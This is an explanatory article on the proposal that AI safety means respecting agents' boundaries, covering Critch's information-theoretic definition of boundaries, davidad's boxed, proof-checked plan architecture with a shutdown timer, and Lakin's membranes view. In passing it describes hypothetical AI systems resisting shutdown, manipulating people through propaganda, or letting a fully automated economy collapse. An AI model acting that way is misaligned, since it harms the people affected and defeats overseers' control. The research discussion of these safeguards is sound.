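# Respect for Agents' Boundaries as a Definition of AI Safety

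## 2022: Andrew Critch defines the boundary of a living system

Respect for boundaries is a proposed standard for AI safety under which powerful AI systems should leave intact whatever separates the inside of a person or other agent from the world around it. Chris Lakin, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Chipmonk, proposed in 2023 and 2024 that much of "AI safety" could mean just this. The proposal addresses the old problem that nobody can write down everything people value, and an AI that pursues an incomplete list may wreck whatever the list leaves out. A specification of what the AI must not break into could be much shorter.

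Such a standard needs an account of "inside" and "breaking in" that does not rely on specifying all of human values. Lakin built on one that Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, developed in 2022 in a series of LessWrong posts. In the index to this *«Boundaries» Sequence*, Critch said the series would connect a missing idea in game theory to gaps in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people want), and those gaps to existential risk.

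### A gap in the theory of bargaining

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) defines a boundary as a physical or cognitive layer that separates a living system from its surroundings and that both the system and outsiders can detect. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a computer firewall and a national border. He considered calling them all membranes.

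Critch first applies boundaries to bargaining theory, which asks how two parties who could both gain from a deal will, or should, split the gain. Its two best-known answers, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, start from a disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs the parties get if the talks fail. The Nash solution picks the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point. Both solutions treat the point as constant, but Critch objects that in real life it depends on how the talks go. For example, someone may go to the police after a threat, whereas they would go home after an ordinary refusal. The disagreement point stays constant only if each side can retreat to a protected place, such as a home that the other side cannot or will not enter.

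For example, suppose two people can share $100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. With payoffs counted in dollars, the Nash solution is an even split. If the first person can do $40 of damage to the second when talks fail, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −40), and the Nash solution gives the first person $70 and the second $30. A fence that prevents the first person from doing this damage returns the disagreement point to (0, 0) and restores the even split.

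Game theory already partly addresses what Critch calls missing. He notes that John Nash wrote about the limitation in 1953. In Nash's model from that year, each side chooses a threat before bargaining, and the threats determine the disagreement point, which is the outcome if bargaining fails. But the model rewards whoever can do more harm and gives no reason to rule out any threat. Critch hopes that boundaries will provide such a reason. Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objected in the comments that biologists and the neuroscientist Karl Friston had long understood why living things need boundaries. Critch agreed and limited his claim to economics, game theory and other fields built on utility.

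In *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) avoids writing that humans "prefer" a boundary to stay intact, because he wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. Preferences are subjective, and an observer can infer them only from behaviour. A boundary shows up in how much information variables share, which different observers can often check by counting bits. His example is AI containment, which means keeping an AI in a "box" from which it can affect the world only through chosen channels. He would define the box by the flow of information rather than rely on the AI to stay inside because people want it there.

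Counting bits can locate a boundary but doesn't give anyone a reason to respect it. Critch offers a separate argument for respecting boundaries, which he labels speculation. He argues that strangers who must get along will tend to settle on rules that all of them can state in common terms, and "do not cross this boundary" is such a rule. He suspects that there is a theorem to this effect but has not proved it.

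### Bits and blankets

One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. The mutual information of two variables, $I(X;Y)$, is the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, on average. If $X$ is a coin toss and $Y$ a photograph of the coin after it landed, the answer is 1. If $Y$ is a toss of some other coin, it is 0. Conditional mutual information is the same reduction for somebody who already knows a third variable $Z$:

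$$I(X;Y\mid Z) = H(X\mid Z) - H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

Here $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. The conditional mutual information $I(X;Y\mid Z)$ is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent given $Z$.

A Markov blanket, a term the computer scientist Judea Pearl coined in 1988, is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. For example, suppose a man in a windowless room keeps a diary, and the weather affects what he writes only through a thermometer wired to a sensor outdoors. The weather and the diary share information, but for anyone who has the thermometer's readings, also knowing the weather doesn't help predict what the diary says. The readings therefore form a Markov blanket. If the roof starts to leak, rain can affect the diary by another route, and the readings are no longer enough. Critch's measure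 of a broken boundary is, in effect, a measure of how much influence bypasses the boundary in this way.

### The definition, step by step

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system as (a) a part of the world with (b) an approximate causal boundary between its interior, which he calls the viscera, and everything else. The boundary has (c) an active part, which carries influence outward, and a passive part, which carries influence inward. The boundary and viscera together (d) make decisions that maintain all four properties. Property (d) is deliberately circular, because the system survives by continuing to be the kind of decision-maker it is.

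To make this exact, Critch treats the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ in which each state depends only on the one before, with room for chance. Each $W_t$ is the complete state of the world and no simplified model of it. He knowingly sets aside relativity and quantum mechanics. Then he splits every state into four components, so that together they leave nothing out and count nothing twice:

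- $V_t$, the viscera;
- $A_t$, the active boundary, meaning the features of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, which one can read as actions;
- $P_t$, the passive boundary, meaning the features that the environment mainly controls, which one can read as perceptions;
- $E_t$, the environment.

With a perfect boundary, the environment can affect the next perceptions but cannot directly affect the next viscera or actions. The viscera can affect the next actions but cannot directly affect the next perceptions or environment. The environment's influence therefore takes two steps to reach the viscera, first from $E$ to $P$ and then from $P$ to $V$.

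Real skins and borders leak, so Critch measures how far a system falls short of this picture. Infiltration is information that flows from the environment to the viscera or the actions without passing through perception. Exfiltration is information that flows from the viscera to the environment or the perceptions without passing through action.

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)$$

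$$\mathrm{Exfil} = \mathrm{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t \mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)$$

The first formula measures how much better an observer who knows the system's present viscera, actions and perceptions could predict its next viscera and actions by also learning the state of the environment. The second measures the flow of information in the other direction, from the viscera to the environment. When both are zero, the system has a perfect information boundary. Real systems only come near to that, so Critch's short name for a boundary is an "approximate directed Markov blanket". Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, puts this in more human terms in his post *Boundaries vs Frames*, where he says that stopping the outside from controlling the inside maintains free will, and keeping inside information in maintains privacy.

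$\mathrm{Agg}$ is any way of combining the steps into one number, and Critch mentions the average, a discounted average and the maximum. The choice matters because a single intrusion can be fatal. If an intruder gets 1 bit into the viscera at only one step out of a thousand, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is 0.001 bits, so a safety standard based on the average could allow that intrusion.

Friston had divided the blanket by direction before Critch did. As *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) explains, Friston's version has sensory states, which the internal states do not affect, and active states, which the external states do not affect. Critch found the resemblance only after drafting his own version, and took it as encouragement. He disagrees with Friston's school about what living systems do. The school holds that they minimise a quantity called free energy, and with it their surprise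 at the world. Critch thinks that many organisms settle for good enough, that they can save energy by cooperating and use it for goals of their own, and that they stay in existence because they tend to go on functioning as decision-makers.

### Whether the person still decides

Property (d) brings in the decision rule. A decision rule $r$ takes the present viscera, actions and perceptions and returns a probability distribution over the next viscera and actions:

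$$r:\ (V_t, A_t, P_t)\ \mapsto\ \text{a distribution over } (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}).$$

The rule $r$ has no access to $E_t$, but the system's actual behavior may also depend on $E_t$. The rule's description error is the gap between the true probabilities and the ones the rule gives. It measures how well $r$ predicts the system, not how wisely the system decides. Critch leaves the choice of measure open and requires only that the error be zero exactly when the rule's probabilities equal the true ones.

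From this he derives the corollary that infiltration is zero if some rule $r$ has zero error at every step. Such a rule gives the true probabilities for the next viscera and actions, and $r$ does not use the environment as an input. So for somebody who knows $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$, learning $E_t$ does not change these probabilities, and the conditional mutual information is zero.

One of Critch's suggested measures allows a sharper statement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise, in bits, of somebody who predicts with one distribution when another is the true one. With it, the average error of any rule at a given step splits in two:

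$$\text{error of } r \;=\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});E_t \mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\;+\;\text{gap between } r \text{ and the best rule}.$$

The best rule is the true distribution of the next viscera and actions given only $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$. The gap is an average KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero when $r$ is the best rule. Infiltration at one step is therefore the smallest average KL error that any decision rule can reach. This is standard information theory. *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap* (2021) lists this minimum as a well-known fact, and *Conditional Mutual Information Constrained Deep Learning for Classification* (2023) derives the same split for the outputs of a classifier.

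The second term matters as much as the first, because zero infiltration guarantees only that some rule describes the person perfectly, not that it is the rule they started with. For example, a person's old rule might have them believe what they perceive 90% of the time and the opposite 10% of the time, until something reverses these proportions. As long as the environment doesn't directly influence each new belief, infiltration is 0 and the boundary is intact by the formula. But the person no longer decides as they used to, and the old rule's error is now about 2.5 bits per step.

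Critch has a condition that would catch this. He calls a rule a good fit over a stretch of time if its total error stays small, which requires low infiltration and also that the system's own states and actions do not spoil the rule's later accuracy. A matching "situation rule" predicts the environment and the perceptions without using the viscera. For the organism to survive, neither rule may reduce the other's future accuracy too much. A safety standard that uses the infiltration formula without the rule is therefore weaker than Critch's full definition, because it protects only the separation and not a particular way of deciding.

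### A worked example

The following toy system does not come from Critch. Each component is a single bit. The environment $E_t$ is a fresh toss of a fair coin at each step, independent of $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$. The person sees each toss one step late, so $P_{t+1} = E_t$. They then remember what they saw, $V_{t+1} = P_t$, and act on what they remembered, $A_{t+1} = V_t$.

Infiltration is 0 bits because someone who knows $V_t$ and $P_t$ can predict the next memory and the next action with certainty, without knowing the current coin.

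Now a device writes the coin directly into memory, so that $V_{t+1} = E_t$ at every step. Someone who knows only the person's own state has a 50% chance of guessing the next memory, while someone who also knows the coin can predict it with certainty. Infiltration is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for this system.

If the device works only 10% of the time, at random, and otherwise leaves the person alone, an observer who doesn't know the coin's result gives a 95% chance that the next memory matches the last perception. Of that, 90% comes from the device being idle and 5% from it firing when the coin happens to agree with the perception. The observer's uncertainty is about 0.286 bits. An observer who knows the coin's result has no uncertainty in the half of cases where coin and perception agree, and about 0.469 bits in the other half, where the odds are 90–10. The average is about 0.234 bits.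 Infiltration is the difference between the two observers' uncertainties, about 0.052 bits. Tampering at a tenth of the steps therefore scores about a twentieth of full tampering, so a threshold that sounds strict in bits can still allow a lot of interference.

Critch's formula can measure infiltration even when the device scrambles the incoming information. If the device sets its new memory to 1 when the coin and the old memory differ, and to 0 when they match, the new memory alone shows no correlation with the coin. The formula conditions on the old memory, which undoes the scrambling, so infiltration is again 1 bit.

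The infiltration formula does not count a lie as infiltration. Suppose the environment shows the person the opposite of every toss, so that $P_{t+1}$ is 1 when $E_t$ is 0 and 0 when it is 1. Each of the person's memories is then false, but infiltration is 0 because the falsehood came in through perception and the memory is an exact copy of the perception. The same holds for propaganda, forged letters and flattery. This is a large omission in a standard meant to constrain AI systems, which mostly reach people through words on a screen. In Part 3b, Critch discusses corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or shut it down. There he does forbid the AI to interfere with a human's perceptions, actions or thoughts in ways that weaken their ability to decide on a correction. The infiltration formula does not contain that requirement, so somebody would have to add it.

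### Crossing a boundary without violating it

Critch uses two paramecia, single-celled organisms that he names Alex and Bailey, to distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. Alex's decision rule includes opening up, under some conditions, to exchange DNA. If Alex does this in a way that leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, then DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. On this view, a crossing is a violation if it bypasses or overrides the decision rule of the living system whose boundary is crossed, regardless of how many bits of information cross.

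A boundary protocol is a rule for when and how a boundary may open. Critch gives familiar human examples. In Part 1, somebody who wants to hug his boss has to ask first. In Part 3b, a householder lets an electrician in to repair the wiring. The consent covers only the repairs, so an electrician who uses a faulty thermostat to send emails from the householder's account has gone beyond it, even though thermostats are electrical. Critch wants AI systems to help people the way an electrician should, pursuing a goal within a limited scope. He describes corrigibility in similar terms, except that there the AI must open its own boundary.

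The same lie is also a problem for the test of the decision rule. If Alex could feed Bailey false signals, Bailey would open up while still following Bailey's own rule. Human law and medicine address this by requiring informed consent. Part 3a has no such requirement, although Critch points there to the Belmont Report, the American statement of ethics for research on human subjects, as a model of how a powerful non-human institution should treat people.

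### Garrabrant's objections

Garrabrant called Part 3a his favourite LessWrong reading of the past year, but rejected two pieces of its construction in the same comment. His earlier theory of Cartesian frames divides the world into agent and environment in a similar way.

Garrabrant doubted that a boundary splits into an active part and a passive part. He would have defined the active part as the smallest piece containing all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part as the smallest piece containing all the information flowing from the environment. Together these cover the boundary, but they may overlap. Critch replied that his definition requires only that each part be "primarily controlled" by one side, and that Shapley values could decide which side that is for each feature of the boundary. The Shapley value is a game-theory method that divides credit for a joint result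 by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If each feature is assigned to the viscera or the environment, whichever has the larger share, the two parts cover the boundary without overlap. Garrabrant admitted that he had been answering an older draft, but he still found the clean split unrealistic, since some features will seem to be under the control of both sides or of neither.

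The dispute affects the measured amounts of infiltration and exfiltration. In a handshake, for example, both people control the grip. If the grip counts as part of one person's active boundary, the other's squeeze is an influence of the environment on that person's actions and adds to infiltration. If the grip counts as perception instead, the squeeze does not add to infiltration, but the person's own effort counts as exfiltration. Shapley values would provide a rule for classifying such features, but the rule would assign a feature with a 51–49 division of control entirely to one side, and a small change in control could move it to the other.

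Garrabrant also objected to Critch's use of a single timeline, which exists before any boundary does and along which the living system persists. Garrabrant suspects that time and boundaries are both fundamentally about which things screen off which others, so a theory of boundaries should not take time for granted. He had no replacement, and in *Boundaries vs Frames* he concedes that saying something interesting with a simple notion of time is better than saying nothing. He also wants a theory that covers memes and algorithms, which have no fixed place in space, and organisms whose environment contains predictions of them. Critch's reply in the comments addressed the split but not the objection about time.

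Another reader pointed to the same weakness with an everyday example, asking how the definition could cover a baby, which starts out inside its mother and acquires boundaries over years. Critch divides the world into the same four parts at every time step, so his definition has no obvious way to represent a boundary forming. From 2023 on, others debated whether this kind of Markov blanket can follow an agent that moves.

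Another difficulty is the length of a step, which Critch left open and did not think crucial. It is crucial in the toy system, where the person sees the coin one step late and remembers it one step after that. Merging each pair of steps into one lets the coin reach memory within a single step, with no recorded perception in between. Infiltration then rises from 0 bits to 1, even though the person has not changed and no device is at work.

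## 2022–2024: davidad adopts boundaries as a constraint on AI plans

Critch's definition leaves open how to get an AI system to respect a boundary. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a way in December 2022, two months after Critch published Part 3a. The AI would search for plans inside a sealed computer system, and a plan would be released only if a mathematical check showed that it obeyed a list of prohibitions. The AI itself would not have to care about boundaries. Dalrymple hoped that most of the prohibitions would come from boundaries.

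### Plans that must pass a check

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad separates three jobs. People, with AI assistants, build a formal model of the world from scientific data and use its terms to specify what they want. A powerful AI then searches for a plan that does well in the model. Other systems carry out the plan in the real world only once there is a proof that the plan meets the specification with high enough probability.

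Nobody knows exactly which model is right, so davidad would use a set of models, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. Suppose the specification requires a 98% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A plan that scores 99.9% in one model and 96% in another fails. If the AI finds no plan that passes, nothing leaves the box, and the project fails without doing harm.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

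A proof of this kind is worth only as much as the specification. Davidad's conjecture about what the specification could contain is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions). It concerns trajectories, which are finite histories of the modelled world. Davidad supposes that there is a set of features $f_1,\dots,f_n$, all of which people can understand, and that each gives a trajectory $\tau$ a score of zero or less:

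$$f_i(\tau)\in(-\infty,0].$$

One can read a score of 0 as "this prohibition holds" and lower scores as worse breaches. If every score is near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is very likely. Keeping every score at 0 with high probability must also be feasible with technology within the reach of science. This excludes lists that would be safe only because nobody could obey them, such as a ban on changing anyone's surroundings at all.

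Lakin puts the idea more simply in *Safety First*: avoiding disaster and getting everything people want may be separate problems, so researchers can solve the first before the second. Davidad endorsed the post and noted that it was mostly quotations from him.

He places the property he is looking for, $Q$, between two others:

$$\text{all principles that humanity's CEV would endorse}\;\Rightarrow\;Q\;\Rightarrow\;\text{don't kill everyone}.$$

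CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. $Q$ has to be weak enough that a fully ethical future would satisfy it and strong enough to rule out extinction. Davidad thought it plausible that some condition in the wide range between these limits is a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that many different minds would form when modelling the same world. He cited Critch and Garrabrant's work on boundaries as a large part of his reason for optimism.

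Another post by davidad from December 2022, quoted by Lakin (2023) in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, helps explain why boundaries appealed to him. He wanted a safety property that he could check even if the AI's way of describing the world was alien and kept changing. A rule against "injury" needs a new translation whenever the AI's concepts change, but one can check in any causal model whether one group of variables influences another by a route that bypasses perception, although somebody still has to work out which variables make up a person.

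*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an April 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, reports his analogy that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects your ears even if you don't understand music. It also reports that he would express most of the prohibitions in terms of violations of Markov blankets. To find missing prohibitions, AI assistants would search for situations in which every prohibition holds but people are still unhappy.

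Kolly and Segerie say davidad is optimistic that such a list could keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. In his post, however, davidad suggests that the coalition running the system might set its time limit at "some number of decades".

A commenter on *Safety First* questioned whether a short list saves much work. He argued that language models are trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value, so anyone with enough control to stop an AI from killing everybody could also tell it to avoid whatever its language model rates as a bad idea. He conceded that this alone would probably fail under strong optimisation, when a powerful AI searches for plans that the language model wrongly rates as good. He added that brevity would matter only to somebody building a mathematical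 framework that cannot handle terabytes of text. Davidad is building such a framework, so the objection bears more on whether AI safety needs one than on whether boundaries would suit it.

### Protection without being valued

In a January 2023 comment, davidad named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target for AI. He thought it much less ambitious and idiosyncratic than "human values", and much less "anti-natural or buck-passing" than corrigibility. Corrigibility is anti-natural in that an AI pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. It passes the buck because it leaves the overseers to decide what the AI should do.

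Davidad's 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* develops both contrasts. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* still uses this list to sort research agendas. Davidad would specify the absence of a catastrophe, and perhaps a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water, rather than human values. He expects even that to take a lot of effort. It would give people time to work on the harder problem of building an AI that pursues what humanity really wants, which he thinks they will have to solve eventually.

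He proposes a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. Nothing that happens after the timer runs out affects the AI's score, so the AI gains nothing by preventing its shutdown. People can then change course, provided the specification has left most of them "physically and mentally intact".

The list also discusses a possible bargain in which superintelligent systems agree to merge their goals. Davidad doubts that humans could be full parties to it. He would keep such systems boxed and take from them only plans for limited tasks, and the plans must provably respect the natural boundaries of humans. He says this could work without AI systems ever valuing humans as ends in themselves. Nobody would have to find out what the AI really wants, but the AI would have no reason of its own to spare anything the specification leaves out.

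A boundaries constraint would probably miss manipulation, since Critch's infiltration formula doesn't count lies. A commenter asked davidad how his plan would prevent AI-driven propaganda from making everyone effectively insane, and argued that specifying this might require specifying all of human values. Davidad's answer relied on other parts of the plan. The score would penalise plans that push the world away from the course it would take without powerful AI. The models would also represent human decisions as deeply uncertain, so that leaving people alone would be the surest way to avoid the penalty. The commenter replied that anything the AI does will have large indirect effects on the future, and asked how the penalty could allow those and still forbid propaganda. Nobody in the exchange defined the penalty precisely enough to answer this.

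### Cancer, violence and a stopped economy

Kolly and Segerie quote davidad as accepting that the system could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer. A knife or a virus comes from the environment, so an AI can stop it before it reaches anyone. Cancer develops inside a person's Markov blanket, so an AI that removed a tumour would cross the boundary it is supposed to preserve.

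The distinction depends on how a harm arises, not on how severe it is. An AI could block the smoke or the virus that would cause a cancer, but it could do nothing about a tumour that begins with a chance copying error in a cell. It could stop a pandemic from spreading, but curing someone already infected raises the same difficulty as curing cancer. This limitation is tolerable for davidad's purpose because cancer kills millions of people but doesn't threaten humanity's existence.

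A case from the comments on Lakin's compilation is more damaging, because it does end in extinction. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everyone dies, even though the AI has violated no one's boundaries. Lakin replied that stopping would be theft if the AI had agreed to support people, but that doesn't help if the AI never agreed to anything. davidad gave a better answer in a comment on his own 2022 post, where he suggested that $Q$ should also guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. But this guarantee does not follow from the boundary rule and has to be added to it.

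### The surgeon

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a written dialogue from February 2024, Lakin and davidad agreed that protecting boundaries would achieve much of safety but not all of it. People would have to specify some things separately, such as clean air and clean water, because an AI could drain a river without entering anybody's body.

Davidad said his ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He took these three categories from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*. Lakin could see how boundaries help with harm and autonomy, but asked for an example about cooperation. Davidad, who said he had not thought much about this, suggested using boundaries to pick out the humans in the AI's model and then defining a cooperative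 game in which they are players. The AI would have to treat them as players even if it could predict them so well that they seemed more like scripted characters in a video game.

Lakin answered that other agents are sovereign from your point of view only while you lack information about their insides. He thought the idea of a boundary no longer holds if you have a detailed brain scan and the means to simulate it. Under Critch's exfiltration formula, the scan itself would be a breach, because information leaves the viscera without passing through action. An AI's predictions based on what people openly do would not be a breach.

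Davidad uses surgery to show why boundaries need protocols. A patient may consent to a surgeon cutting out a tumour, but without boundary protocols, neither of them could stop an overzealous protector of boundaries from blocking the operation.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI must only avoid violating boundaries itself or must also defend them against everyone else. Under the first requirement, the AI could not operate on anyone but would leave a human surgeon alone, while under the second it would stop the surgeon too. In his January 2023 comment, davidad writes of defending boundaries, but his August 2023 list requires only that plans not violate them. According to a footnote to the 2022 post, only the effects of the AI's own actions would count towards the scores during a fixed initial period, which implies that breaches by other people would count later.

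The surgeon is also a problem for $Q$. People would surely endorse operations that patients agree to, so the principles people would endorse do not imply a flat ban on crossing the skin, and the first arrow in davidad's diagram fails. Banning only crossings without permission could restore the arrow, but the specification would then need a formal definition of permission. Davidad considered Critch's full vision of boundary protocols "strictly superior" to his own use of boundaries, but did not see how to fill in the mathematics. He hoped Critch could explain how at an upcoming workshop.

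Davidad also agreed with Garrabrant that the single clock in Critch's definition is inadequate. He preferred a partial order, which orders two events only if one causally precedes the other. In 2023, a commenter said that some of the plan's mathematics, including the mathematics of boundaries, seemed unfinished. Davidad called this "basically correct" and gave the plan about a 30% chance of working in time. He has since taken the work into a programme at ARIA, a British government research funder.

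### Boundaries that somebody has to choose

Evan Miyazono, commenting on the dialogue, raised cases in which the facts may not determine a single boundary. He asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries rest on the continuation of life, and how much of a toxin you can give somebody before it counts as a violation. On toxins, he considered the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol, and found no universal rule.

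The formulas do not supply a threshold either. Infiltration measures information, and a harmless gas may carry as much information into the body as a deadly one. Somebody has to set the threshold by considering harm, which depends on what people care about.

Miyazono saw an advantage in admitting this, because an AI that adopted legally protected boundaries would be easier to deploy. Culture and law already set the boundaries of property and towns. He guessed that boundaries based on facts alone might still be enough to preserve life. But where the law sets the boundaries, the specification incorporates human preferences, which Critch had hoped to treat as less fundamental than boundaries.

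### What philosophers had already worked out

Deontology, the family of moral theories that put duties before outcomes, includes prohibitions that hold even when breaking them would do some good. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that AI systems with standard deontological principles need not be especially safe. Many deontologists think the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Every life contains some harm, so an AI with this principle might conclude that nobody should have children, and sterilise people or persuade them to let humanity die out.

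D'Alessandro thinks libertarian deontology, which starts from each person's ownership of themselves, may avoid some of these problems, because creating a person does not obviously use that person without consent. In a 2023 online discussion of a draft, he said that boundary-based ethics has much in common with this tradition. He urged supporters of boundary-based ethics to read the existing literature, which goes back at least to Robert Nozick in the 1970s, before reinventing it. Davidad replied that his phrase "night watchman" came from Nozick, who used it for a state limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts.

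Nozick had also distinguished a limit on what you may do yourself from a goal of minimising violations by everyone. Lakin faced the same distinction when a commenter suggested that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right. He wondered whether his theory would need to minimise "net boundary violations", but disliked how close that came to utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most good overall. An AI that minimised net violations could violate one person's boundaries to protect those of several others.

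D'Alessandro's hard cases for libertarians include a monopolist who takes all of a scarce vital resource and a hobbyist who engineers deadly viruses in a garage. The hobbyist complicates davidad's claim about pandemics, because the garage lies behind a boundary of the kind Critch describes and the virus crosses nobody else's boundary until it escapes. If an AI waits until then, it may act too late, but to enter the garage earlier it needs a rule for when danger justifies entry. D'Alessandro doubts that libertarian deontology offers a simple route to safety.

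He also pointed the boundary theorists to the republican tradition in political philosophy, which distinguishes interference from domination. A slave whose kindly master never interferes is still under the master's power. By the same reasoning, an AI that respected every boundary would still dominate people if they could do nothing were it to stop respecting them. Davidad's timer partly addresses this concern because people can choose a new course each time it runs out, though it helps less the longer he sets it.

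## 2023–2024: Chris Lakin proposes intact membranes as the meaning of safety

Davidad needed boundaries for one part of one system's specification, but Lakin thought they might define safety more generally. In May 2023 he published *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, which set out how davidad applied boundaries to alignment, and davidad endorsed it. ("MVP" stands for "minimum viable product", software developers' term for the simplest version worth releasing.) Lakin (2024) then suggested in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that an agent's safety might largely consist in preserving its membrane.

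Lakin gives three examples. A bacterium survives only if its membrane holds, a nation keeps its sovereignty only if nobody invades it, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. In each, an intact membrane is necessary for safety. A definition also needs the converse, that anything with an intact membrane is safe. Lakin comes close to claiming this when he writes that you don't die if nobody violates your physical boundary. That is false if taken literally, because people can starve with their skin unbroken. But he also says that membranes cover only "a good chunk" of safety, and that safety is less than full alignment. He asked readers for examples of harm that doesn't pierce a membrane, and they gave many.

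Lakin prefers the word "membrane" because he has living things in mind, which maintain their separation against disturbance. In the companion post *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Lakin (2024) compares a membrane to physical distance. Somebody a thousand miles away is hard to shoot, and a membrane gives similar protection to an agent that can't move away from a threat. A membrane is also selective. A bacterium uses channels in its membrane to take in energy and keep out toxins, so a membrane doesn't have to be closed to be intact, as long as the agent still controls it.

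Like Critch, Lakin wants a standard that doesn't depend on preferences. An AI could respect a bacterium by leaving its membrane working, without any theory of what bacteria prefer. Lakin adopts Critch's infiltration as the measure, with low infiltration indicating that nothing has pierced the membrane. He was less sure about exfiltration, which would cover mind-reading. He compares the two directions to computer permissions in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*. Only you can observe your own experience, which is like permission to read a file, and only you can control your actions, which is like permission to write to it.

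The world contains many Markov blankets, and nobody wants an AI to defend all of them, so somebody has to decide which membranes count. Lakin hopes that people can specify or agree on a minimal membrane for each agent or moral patient that humanity values. The proposal therefore still relies on human values to choose whom to protect, although it doesn't need a full account of what each protected being values.

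### Control over one's own inside

In Lakin's proposal, an intact membrane gives you safety and control over whatever lies inside it, but guarantees nothing about the world outside. This makes the standard non-paternalistic. An AI that follows it has no right to stop you from smoking or marrying badly, because those decisions are yours, and it has no duty to make you happy.

Lakin had worked on the moral side of this in 2023, in response to a problem about defining harm. Some formal definitions compare a person's action with a default action, which someone has to choose. For example, a doctor who ignores a heart attack seems to have done harm, while a mule farmer who can't treat one has not. Lakin's proposed default is "individual sovereignty". Alice cannot control Bob's actions or observe his experience, so a workable morality can't depend on her forcing him to do things he hasn't agreed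 to. By default she minds her own business, though people can add duties by agreement, as a doctor does by taking on a patient.

Lakin also has to explain laws that require bystanders to rescue people in danger. He says everyone "agrees" to these laws by living in a society that has them. David Hume criticized this kind of tacit consent in 1748, comparing it to the consent of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. If living somewhere counts as agreement, a government could add almost any duty to the default.

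Powerful AI creates another difficulty for Lakin's argument, which starts from the fact that people can't control one another's minds. If a system could predict and steer people well enough, that would no longer be true, and forcing people would become workable. The argument would then need a moral reason for leaving people in control of themselves, just when that protection matters most.

Restraining AI systems is only one way to keep membranes intact. In Lakin's example, a sword can stab a cat only if the sword exists, it meets the cat, and the cat can't resist it. One can therefore remove threats, keep them away from their targets, or make the targets tougher. *Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* compares the first kind of protection with keeping a child indoors all day. Letting the child become better at self-defence instead leaves the child with more autonomy. For adults,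 this could mean better vaccines, stronger encryption, or an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages.

A commenter worried that people would use such defences to attack others, as they have with almost all weapons. Lakin shared the worry but thought encryption was an exception, because a well-encrypted computer is no better at breaking into other computers. The filtering assistant raises a different problem, because it controls much of what its owner perceives and the owner needs some way to know that it isn't itself manipulating them.

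### Davidad defines piercing

A commenter on Lakin's January 2024 post asked what "piercing" a membrane means and whether seven example cases would count. Davidad replied that a boundary divides the variables in a causal model, not physical space. The causal model is a simplified version of a more detailed model of the physical world. Under his definition, someone pierces the boundary if their action widens the gap in predictive accuracy between the simplified model and the best model that has the same variables but lets influences cross the boundary in any way.

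In symbols that are not davidad's own, let $M$ be the simplified model of a typical person, in which all outside influence arrives through perception. Let $M^+$ be the best model with the same variables and no such restriction. If $a$ is the action in question and $a_0$ is what would have happened instead, then

$$\Delta(a)=\text{error}_a(M)-\text{error}_a(M^+),\qquad a\ \text{pierces the boundary if}\ \Delta(a)>\Delta(a_0).$$

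Davidad applied his definition to the seven cases as follows.

| Somebody... | Does it pierce? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| speaks and distracts you | Probably not | The sound reaches you through your senses in the usual way. |
| destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | A safety plan needs separate goals, such as supplying food and clean water. |
| withholds a cure while you are dying | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact. |
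| seals your house in concrete with you inside | Probably | People can typically walk to nearby streets, and now you can't. |
| gives you, free, food you would have bought | Probably not | You have the usual control over whether to accept it. |
| offers a bad trade that an advertisement has primed you to accept | Definitely not | The offer exploits a tendency that the person making it did not corrupt. |
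| shows you the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works as human influence normally does. |

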